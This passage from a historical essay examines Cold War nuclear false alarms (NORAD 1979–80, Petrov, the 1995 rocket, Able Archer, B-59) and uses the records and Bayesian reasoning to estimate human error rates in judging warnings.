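After June 3, NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by running the live system in the same configuration. It succeeded on the afternoon of June 6. Technicians had added a program to block false messages, but it did not stop this one, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater put the start at 3:38 p.m. and Budura puts it at 3:49, an 11-minute difference for an alarm that Brown says lasted 17 minutes. By Budura's times, the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference at 3:51, NORAD reported a minute later that the sensors showed nothing, and the conference ended at 3:53. The officers had evidently learned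 something since the first alarm. But the second alarm happened partly because NORAD had chosen to look for a dangerous fault on equipment still connected to the bomber force.

There is slight doubt about whether the faulty circuit was the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected part, which cost 46 cents, to fail again in tests. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence, according to the National Security Archive.

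### Causes and catches

| Alarm | What failed | Who or what exposed the error | Independent data | How far forces moved | Likely conclusion from the display alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar or its software took something, perhaps a falling rocket body, for a missile | The duty officer, who waited for confirmation | Other West Coast radars | Odom mentions no movement | One missile launched |
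| November 9, 1979 | Test data reached the live display, by an unknown route | Officers who compared the display with the sensors | Satellites and radars, partly over direct lines | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off; accounts differ on nuclear forces | Mass attack |
| March 15, 1980 | No equipment; an early projection included North America | Officers who followed the missiles to impact | None needed beyond further tracking | SAC changed its readiness; the president's command aircraft began to roll | Possible attack, then a test |
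| May 28, 1980 | Circuit in NORAD's message computer | Duty officers; the count vanished in six seconds | Direct sensor indications | None | Probably a glitch |
| June 3, 1980 | The same circuit | Officers at all the command posts | Direct sensor indications; NORAD's own screens | Bomber crews started engines; the president's command aircraft taxied; a Pacific command aircraft took off | Fault, if it compared several posts; possibly an attack, if it saw only SAC's screen |
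| June 6, 1980 | The same circuit, during an attempt to reproduce the fault | NORAD's staff, within minutes | Direct sensor indications; NORAD's own screens | Bomber crews started engines | As on June 3 |

Only four of the six, those of October, November, March and June 3, reached a Threat Assessment Conference.

### Did anyone wake Brzezinski?

Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, published the best-known story from these months as Brzezinski had told it to him. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was within a minute of telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his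 wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour.

Accounts differ on the date of the call. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places it on November 9, 1979, and UPI (2019) reports that the alarm that day began at 3 a.m. Kimball dates the call to June 3, 1980. Brzezinski gave the date as November 19, 1979, in a 2013 interview recounted in WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, but none of the six alarms occurred that day.

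The details in Gates's account come from more than one event. He blames exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm. The hour and the missile counts fit June 3 better. That alarm ran from 2:26 to 2:59, and SAC's display went from about 200 missiles to 2,020, while the November screens showed 1,400. The whole assessment in November took less than six minutes, which left little time for three telephone calls and the waits between them. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

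Odom's notes also raise doubt about whether he woke Brzezinski at all. After the October alarm, he had to explain to Brzezinski what the conference had been like, and he remarked that the switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly. The National Security Archive quotes his note on the June 3 conference: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". If that note also went to Brzezinski, it would be an odd one to send if Odom had just woken him with news of 2,200 missiles.

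The November record has a similar gap. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter that nobody had told any responsible official about the alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as propaganda and urged a sharp reply, but he did not make the obvious objection that he had told Brzezinski. These omissions don't disprove the story, because Odom had no need to remind Brzezinski of something they would both have remembered, and short notes leave things out.

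Officials told reporters in November that the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). If Odom woke Brzezinski that day, the officials misled the press. If he did not, their statement may have been true, and the most frightening evidence of how close an alarm came to reaching the president is a mistaken recollection. An estimate of human error should not depend on the account of the calls until someone finds a record of them.

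### Brown's assurance

In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum dated June 13, 1980, Brown (1980) suggested that Carter tell the public that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, however they arose, and that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. He also acknowledged that SAC had alerted its crews and told them to start their engines within two minutes.

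These statements are compatible because a bomber crew that has started its engines can shut them down again. Brown described the engine starts as planned precautions to keep the aircraft from being trapped on the ground. The record supports his account of what had happened, since nobody took an irreversible step in any of the six alarms. But his "no chance" was a prediction about every future alarm, and six successes are not enough to support it. A week earlier he had told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious".

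The flight of the Pacific Command's airborne command post is harder to fit into the reassuring account. By Hart and Goldwater's reconstruction, staff at all the command posts were already convinced that the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference on June 3. He called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the standard procedures for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's aircraft for take-off. The aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. People had judged the warning correctly, but their own procedure still led to a military movement afterward. The president's command aircraft had also taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown, but the Pentagon's watch officer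 told its crew to hold.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argues that nervous officers might have launched the bombers in response to some of them if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been in crisis. In June 1980, reporters raised a related danger, that Soviet officers could see the American alert on their own warning systems and react to it. A defense official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. The six outcomes therefore depended partly on events outside the command posts, which Brown's safeguards did not control.

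Brown also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers busy tracing stray data could have handled a real attack that followed. After June, SAC changed its rules so that it would not normally send crews to their aircraft on a report from NORAD's computer unless direct sensor data or a statement of confidence from NORAD supported it. The change makes a repeat of June 3 less likely, but it also delays crews if the first report is true.

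The officials who wrote these papers had a stake in how others would judge the system, and they did not always favor outside scrutiny. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a State Department (1979) memorandum that such false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written in June 1980, Odom wanted an outside commission because critics would not accept a review by Brown's own department. By July he was arguing against a White House study of accidental nuclear war, warning in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980) that it could open debates about the vulnerability of the command system, "debates we cannot win". The timings and causes in the secret memoranda are probably more reliable than the judgments, because several offices recorded the same events and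 colleagues could more easily notice an error of fact.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronic part of the system had produced the error in June and the human part had correctly evaluated it. This fairly describes the officers at their consoles, but they were mostly evaluating the output of other machines. Crediting people alone for June 3 leaves out the satellites and radars that correctly showed no attack. The label "machine failure" leaves them out too, along with the decisions to test on a live computer in November and to recreate a known fault on one in June.

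The six alarms give some evidence of how officers perform when a display shows an attack but the sensors behind it detect nothing or give conflicting readings. The officers quickly doubted the display and kept their response reversible. The alarms don't show how the same officers would judge a false attack that both the satellites and the radars appeared to confirm.

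## Close calls known mainly from testimony

American officials wrote down what happened in the alarms of 1979 and 1980, usually within days. Four other close calls are at least as famous, but historians know what the people involved thought and did mostly from memoirs and interviews, some recorded decades later. The four are the satellite alarm on Petrov's shift in September 1983, a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alarm in January 1995, the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, and the American hunt for the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962.

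Popular accounts usually present these cases as times when someone's good judgment prevented a nuclear war. This description combines three claims that each need separate evidence. A decision is correct if it fits the facts as they later turned out. It is typical if most people in the same job would have made it in the same situation. It is decisive if the opposite decision would probably have led to the use of nuclear weapons. An estimate of human error depends mainly on whether a decision was typical, which is hard to learn from one person's story.

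### The satellite alarm of September 26, 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the command center south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet system of early-warning satellites. The military had formally accepted Oko for service only in December 1982 (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Computers detected launches automatically from the satellites' data. Shortly after midnight they reported one launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Petrov remembered five missiles in all.

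The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a low angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would dim any sunlight reflected from clouds. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximized the reflection. This may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light.

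Petrov had a harder problem than the American officers of November 1979 and June 1980, who could check a false display against working sensors. In 1983 sunlight had misled the satellite system itself, and Petrov's crew found no malfunction when they checked the equipment and software. They had one partial check, because operators could look at the satellite's picture without the computer's interpretation, and they saw no launch in it. The picture was not independent of the computer's warning, since both came from the same satellite, but looking at it bypassed the software, which was the part that had failed. A program could also make this check.

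Petrov's other reasons were more general. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in that tense autumn. He also knew that the system was new and produced false alarms.

Ground radars did not confirm the launches, as many retellings mention, but this could not have helped Petrov much at the time. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he made his decision, largely on a guess, less than five minutes after the alert began. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that Russian satellites can detect an American land-based missile tens of minutes before it rises above the radars' horizon. The radars would therefore have shown nothing in those first five minutes even if the attack had been real.

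The small number of missiles mattered more, and it was due to luck. Forden suggests that if the reflection had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. Sources differ on the number. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, writes that the system indicated a "mass launch", which would weaken Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning. Podvig describes several missiles, as Petrov did in his interviews.

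### What one correct call can show

Petrov was right that no missiles were coming. In a 2013 interview, he said he had never been sure of this and put the odds at fifty-fifty. If his decision was close to a guess, it reveals little about his ability to recognize false warnings.

Suppose that one officer can tell true warnings from false ones nine times in ten, and another tosses a coin. Faced with a false warning, the first is right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. If we had no idea which of them was on duty, one correct call would raise the probability that it was the skilled officer from 50 percent to

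0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent. It would take four correct calls in a row to raise it above 90 percent. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking would do even better on this test. Nothing suggests that Petrov was such an officer. But to rule it out, we would need to know how he responded to a true warning, or to a drill that he believed was real.

Petrov's estimate of the odds is also hard to take literally. The invented numbers used earlier were one serious false warning a year and a one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack each year. With those numbers, a new warning would be real about one time in a thousand, and the details of this one should have made it even less credible. Even in a year when war seemed a hundred times more likely, the warning would be real only about one time in eleven. Petrov may have been describing how uncertain he felt.

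If he did believe the odds were even, he could still have had good reason to call the alarm false. That choice would have depended on the harm each mistake could do, not on any special skill at spotting false warnings. Reporting a false attack as real could have helped start a war. Reporting a real attack as false would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond, but planners had designed the missile force so that part of it would survive a first strike and could retaliate.

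### Would another officer have done the same?

Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have followed their instructions and reported an attack. He credited his own decision to his civilian training. His opinion is some evidence because he knew these people, but nobody tested it.

His decision alone is weak evidence of how many duty officers would have called the alarm false. If only one in twenty would have, there was still a 5 percent chance that one of them was on duty that night. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a single such decision rules out only rates below 5 percent, so the true rate could have been one in ten or nine in ten.

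An episode from the mid-1970s gives better evidence about Soviet officers in general. According to Podvig, a technical fault automatically ordered about thirty command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. One center obeyed, and all the others recognized that the order was a mistake. This suggests that Soviet officers often disbelieved their machines. But we can't infer a refusal rate for Petrov's job from it, because these officers were ordered to raise their alert level, whereas Petrov was warned of an attack in progress. The centers also all received the same faulty order, so whatever revealed the mistake at one could have revealed it at the others.

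### What Petrov's report could have set in motion

Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Podvig writes that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff in Moscow, and that Petrov then reported that he judged it false. Chatham House also describes him as passing the information on. If the alarm was automatic, he could not have kept it from Moscow by staying silent, and his contribution was to tell his superiors how to interpret it.

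At least three more command posts stood above him: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff found an alarm credible, its duty officer would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which enabled the command system to carry out a launch order, something it was physically unable to do in peacetime. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

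On this account, if Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, the worst likely result would have been a preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous, because it would have authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if its staff detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. But there would have been no explosions to detect unless something else went wrong.

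Officers higher in the chain did catch other false alarms. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile track used for calibration as real. Neither mistake activated the retaliation procedure.

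Other sources suggest that the Soviet Union was more willing to launch before an attack landed. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive in 2025 describes a Soviet doctrine of launching on warning. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of launching on warning, but argues that planners rejected it as their main option, partly because their radars would detect the missiles too late. He also argues that officers knew the early-warning system was unreliable.

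Podvig's account is more specific about the steps and draws on people who worked in the Soviet missile program. He finds no evidence that the higher command centers were ready to believe the alarm, but he says that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent. Miles reports that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgment immediately, and takes this as a sign that its officers did not expect an attack. But Petrov had told them the alarm was false. They might have been slower to dismiss it if he had confirmed it, and he believed that nobody would have contradicted him.

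His decision was therefore correct and useful, but probably not decisive. It could have been decisive if several other people had then made mistakes.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of a written record. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, described the alarm in a Russian military history journal in 1993, and most of the personal details come from interviews Petrov gave years later. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for not recording the events in the duty log.

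### The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995

In the standard version of the 1995 case, an alarm did reach the head of state. Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On a Russian early-warning radar, it resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The spent third stage then coasted into view, following the rocket at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at a similar height and speed to a Trident.

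The single rocket, though heading away from Russia, could have been the start of a large attack. It crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take toward Moscow, and nuclear explosions high on that path could have blinded Russian radars to an attack that followed. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have made a lone rocket reassuring. The rule worked in 1983, but it would be dangerous as a general rule for people or machines.

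Russian officers had good evidence against a large attack, because their satellites were watching the American land-based missile fields and showed no launches. But the satellites could not reliably detect Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic or the Pacific, and a Trident from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

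It is unclear whether President Boris Yeltsin had to decide anything. The day after the launch, he announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects a Russian president to his military commanders. Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale attack, but also that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming. The 2000 article that Podvig co-wrote described Yeltsin as directly involved in the decision not to retaliate, but by 2025 Podvig doubted that Yeltsin had used the terminal during the alarm at all. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story had confirmed it, and there was some evidence that aides had demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

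Yeltsin's announcement is weak evidence by itself, since a president might well prefer a story in which he took charge. Other official news that day was no more reliable. The Russian news agency Interfax cited a defense ministry source in reporting that missile defenses had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defenses in the region.

If Podvig is right, the president made no decision, so the case should not count as a test of how presidents judge warnings. If Yeltsin did join a conference, the standard procedure would have let him and his commanders issue only the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so. Either way, officers below the president had to work out what the radar had detected, and historians know almost nothing about how they reached their conclusion. An earlier human failure is easier to identify. Norway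 had announced the launch in advance, but its notice probably never reached the radar operators.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise in which NATO headquarters staff practiced the messages and decisions that would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended on November 11, 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, and involved no false warning from a sensor. Historians disagree over whether Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

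The claim that they did began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on November 8 or 9 that reported an alert at American bases. No such telegram has turned up in the archives. Miles argues that much of the later literature repeats Gordievsky's recollection, directly or through other authors, so many books can look like independent sources when together they are closer to one.

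American intelligence supplied a second line of evidence. Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise, reported in a 1989 memorandum that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House, investigated his concerns and concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried", and that at least some of their forces seemed to be preparing to preempt a NATO strike or to counterattack. The State Department later published the memorandum in its official history of American foreign policy, but removed it when republishing the volume in 2025.

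Miles objects that these documents show what Americans believed about Soviet fears, not what Soviet leaders believed. He relies instead on the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and on interviews with former officials. East German intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance and described the nuclear part as a training goal. The Soviet Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters when it met on November 15. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, which Miles gives as the day the exercise moved to nuclear use and which would be a strange time to relax if commanders feared a hidden attack. This timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he also gives November 7–11 as the nuclear part of the exercise.

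The National Security Archive (2018) answers with documents from the Soviet side. In a February 1983 instruction, the KGB told its stations abroad that NATO might disguise a nuclear attack as maneuvers. Eight days after the exercise, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. His article could have been propaganda, but a confidential General Staff journal made the same point in February 1984. The lack of any mention in the Politburo's minutes may also mean little, because the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was ill and governed from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to the hospital.

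Both sides cite the same general, Viktor Yesin, who served in the Strategic Rocket Forces. He told one interviewer that his and other nuclear units had gone on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was constantly monitoring the exercise. In another interview, he said that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. These statements are compatible if the alert was a precaution. The General Staff article and the East German reports are also compatible, because Soviet officers could have recognized that this was an exercise and still worried that a later one might hide an attack.

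The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The National Security Archive acknowledges there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. The documents are good evidence that Soviet officials feared an American first strike at some point in those years, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders expected one that week.

Perroots made the human decision in this case. He saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in response. If nobody was planning an attack, he was correct, but he may not have known enough to deserve much credit. *1983's close brush with nuclear war*, in The Raven, quotes the advisory board's judgment that his decision was "fortuitous, if ill informed". If he had had full information about the Soviet alert, he might have been more likely to recommend raising the American alert to match.

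Two senior CIA officials warned that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". They didn't estimate how many officers would do so, and they had a reason to stress the danger because they were arguing for better intelligence support to commanders. Whether his decision was decisive depends on which side of the historians' dispute is right. If Soviet commanders were confident that they were watching an exercise, they would probably have tolerated an American alert as part of it. If they were already preparing to preempt, an alert could have confirmed their fears.

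### Submarine B-59, October 27, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers used practice depth charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its officers had a nuclear torpedo on board and could not reach Moscow, whereas Petrov had no weapons and Perroots could only advise. The American crews recorded the depth charges in their ships' logs, but historians know what the Soviet officers said to one another only from a few men who spoke or wrote about it decades later.

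The best-known witness is Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, whose recollections appear in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that they would sink the American ships and die themselves. A news report from the same year, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, gives a larger role to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, who was also on board. Peace News compares Orlov's story with those of two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov. Arkhipov gave his own account in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997).

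| Account | Where the danger arose | Who moved toward firing | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov, in Mozgovoi's book | Underwater, during the bombardment | Savitsky | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface |
| Lawrence Journal-World | Underwater, after a practice charge hit | Savitsky, who ordered the torpedo assembled | Arkhipov told him that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met |
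| Leonenko and Mikhailov, in Peace News | Underwater | Savitsky, who ordered the torpedo prepared | Savitsky changed his mind |
| Arkhipov | On the surface, under low-flying aircraft | Nobody; he avoided the subject of nuclear use | He did not describe a refusal |

None of these accounts describes the vote in the popular version, in which Savitsky and Maslennikov wanted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. In Orlov's recollection, Savitsky calmed down before he consulted the other two. Only the newspaper describes Arkhipov arguing against him. Peace News states that Savitsky needed both officers' consent to fire, and that Arkhipov probably helped to change his mind. Arkhipov's influence is plausible, since he was a senior officer and Savitsky did confer with him, but it is an inference.

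Arkhipov remembered a different danger. In passages that History News Network quotes, he described American aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters above the submarine, firing more than 300 cannon shells and shining searchlights. The light blinded Savitsky, who was too shocked to give orders. Arkhipov thought Savitsky might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were underwater, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive reads this as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. His account could also mean that Arkhipov did not consider the scene underwater the most dangerous moment, or that he preferred not to embarrass a fellow officer in public.

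The archive's earlier collection called Orlov's description of the torpedo order "controversial". Leonenko and Mikhailov support his description, which makes it fairly credible, but they add much less support for the story of Arkhipov's refusal.

The decision not to fire was correct, because the Americans were trying to make the submarine surface, not sink it. It also came closer than Petrov's to deciding the outcome, since no higher command post could have reviewed an order to fire. A nuclear explosion among American warships at the height of the crisis might well have led to retaliation, though nobody can know whether the two governments would have stopped there.

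It is harder to judge whether the decision was typical. None of the brigade's four submarines fired a nuclear torpedo, but their crews did not all face the same conditions. On B-59 the temperature reached about 120°F (49°C), and some sailors lost consciousness as the oxygen ran low. B-59 was also the only one of the four carrying the brigade's chief of staff, Arkhipov. If his advice did matter, crews without such an officer might have behaved differently.

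As with the warning crews, the score also depends on whom we count as the decision-maker. If three of the accounts are right, Savitsky by himself came close to a catastrophic mistake, but the officers as a group succeeded after conferring.

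## Counts of false warnings and what they say about human error

Calculating an error rate requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which someone could have made the error. Individual stories like Petrov's don't provide one. The American warning conferences come closer to providing one, because NORAD counted them and released the totals for some years.

If an error means a wrong launch, there were no errors. Depending on what counts as a trial, the same seven years of American records contain either six trials or 19,000, and zero errors in 19,000 trials is much stronger evidence that people rarely make this error than zero in six.

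### What NORAD counted

Marsh gives NORAD's totals for 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

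Hart and Goldwater report the same numbers for 1979. Their 1980 figures cover only the first half of the year, with 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats, and fit the full-year totals. Both sets of figures came from the Air Force's warning staff, so the match rules out copying errors but not mistakes in the original count.

Most of these conferences did not involve alarming false warnings. The satellites compared each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Engineers had to make the sensors sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so officers had many harmless detections to evaluate. They also held routine conferences when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor. Some conferences followed correct detections of real launches. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes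 the Pentagon starting a display conference as soon as NORAD's sensors picked up a missile launch, so that NORAD could say whether the missile threatened North America.

The number of conferences on possible threats rose sixfold in six years. Marsh offers three explanations other than a worsening system: new and more sensitive sensors that operators had to calibrate and test, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for convening a conference.

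Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers or communications equipment. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such messages might occur two or three times a year. The best-known American alarms, those of November 1979 and June 1980, therefore belong to the category with the least reliable denominator for calculating error rates.

Writers on nuclear accidents often repeat a larger figure, 20,784 false indications of attack between 1977 and 1984, or about seven a day. Someone probably got it by adding up the routine conferences. These total 17,796 through 1983, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, in line with the preceding years. If the figure also included the possible threats, only 1,989 conferences would remain for 1984, a little over half the average for the previous four years. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, the figure includes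 only conferences that NORAD did not class as possible threats.

### Where later documents disagree

White House memoranda allow a partial check on NORAD's count of Threat Assessment Conferences, the smallest column in its table. On June 21, 1978, the Pentagon called one at 4:42 p.m. and ended it seven minutes later, when NORAD found a computer error in a North Dakota radar's system. That radar tracks missiles late in their flight, so an attack that no earlier sensor had detected was very unlikely from the start. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that it was the third such conference that year, but NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978.

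Either the table is incomplete or NORAD and the White House counted differently. Odom wrote in October 1979 that the lowest level of warning that reached him occurred two or three times a year, which is consistent with either explanation. The records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) all come from Carter's presidential library, so they cannot be used to check the totals after he left office in January 1981.

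Not all of the Threat Assessment Conferences concerned false warnings, either. In March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real but were mistaken for a threat. Marsh counts all six conferences as false alarms and writes that the sensor site had no launch on its display in any of them. The claim about the display doesn't fit March 1980, or October 1979, when a radar produced the false track.

Nor does the last column show how far forces moved, since it leaves out June 6, 1980, when bomber crews started their engines.

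No Missile Attack Conference is publicly known to have been held in response to a real warning. President Carter joined a simulated one in October 1977 and may have authorized a retaliatory launch during it, according to documents that the National Security Archive posted in 2024. Because it was a drill, it isn't a test of how a president would respond to a false warning.

### What zero launches can show

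Zero launches do not mean that the probability of a launch is zero. Suppose that every false warning has the same unknown probability p of ending in a wrong launch. Before looking at the record, treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of n false warnings in a row without a launch is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after seeing such a run we should weight each value of p by that amount. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives

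f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2). With 95 percent probability, p lies below

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

The table applies both formulas to different choices of trial.

| What counts as a trial | n | Mean estimate of p | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false warning on which an American president had to decide | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| The Norwegian rocket of 1995, if Yeltsin had to decide | 1 | 33% | 78% |
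| A US Threat Assessment Conference, 1977–1983 | 6 | 12.5% | 35% |
| A US display conference on a possible threat, 1977–1983 | 999 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Any US display conference, 1977–1983 | 18,795 | 0.005% | 0.016% |

Correcting the number of Threat Assessment Conferences changes the bound only slightly. It is 31 percent if we include Odom's extra conference and 39 percent if we instead leave out the real launches of March 1980. Counting a different kind of conference changes the bound by a factor of about 2,000.

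The last three rows all describe the same seven years without a launch. Multiplying each bound by its number of trials gives about two launches for the Threat Assessment Conferences and about three for either count of display conferences. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that would have produced two or three wrong launches in that time. Counting different events as trials hardly changes this total, but it does change the error rate per warning, which people usually compare with an AI's score.

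With few trials, the result also depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior assumes that, before any evidence, a leader is as likely as not to launch on a false warning. Someone with more faith in leaders might start as confident as if 98 false warnings had already passed without a launch. After one real false warning without a launch, that person's upper bound would be 3 percent, compared with 78 percent for someone who started with the uniform prior, even though both calculated correctly. With 999 trials, the two would nearly agree.

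The larger denominators have a different weakness, because they pool warnings that were not equally hard to judge. Suppose any competent officer would have dismissed 990 of the 999 possible threats at a glance, and the other nine looked like an attack. Nine hard cases without a launch put the upper bound for hard cases at 26 percent. The pooled figure of 0.3 percent would be correct as an average but badly misleading about the next hard case.

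### How often officers passed a warning on

In a display conference, officers decide only whether a warning should go further. Between one and six of the 999 conferences on possible threats led to a Threat Assessment Conference, or at most 0.6 percent.

The average includes a sharp drop in the rate of Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980. From 1978 to 1980 there were six, compared with 297 display conferences on possible threats, a rate of 2 percent. From 1981 to 1983 there were 659 display conferences and no Threat Assessment Conferences. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of having none would have been less than one in 500,000.

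Marsh's account of the procedures suggests why. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process there and look for a fault in the computers at Cheyenne Mountain. The officers may have been no better at judging warnings than their predecessors, but they were working under a different rule. A human baseline that averaged the two periods would therefore be inaccurate for both.

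Passing a warning on is not always a mistake, as the alarm of March 1980 showed. Still, this rate is the best human baseline for an AI built to sort warnings for duty officers. Comparing such a system with the 35 percent bound for Threat Assessment Conferences would be unfair to the officers, because that bound concerns a later decision by other people.

### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used the same totals to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Their fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a failure, starts with false indications of attack. In their model, these occur at random, and each leads to war only if several conditions are met. They multiplied the yearly rate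 of each kind of false indication by the probabilities of its conditions, then added the results to get the yearly rate of mistaken launches.

In calm periods, a false warning that reaches a threat assessment leads to a launch only if it goes on to a Missile Attack Conference or its Russian equivalent and a leader then decides to launch. In a crisis, a warning that has only reached a display conference can also become just as serious if nobody resolves it before the time for a decision runs out. The third source of false indications is a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

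Most of the inputs are probability distributions, and the computer draws from them 10,000 times.

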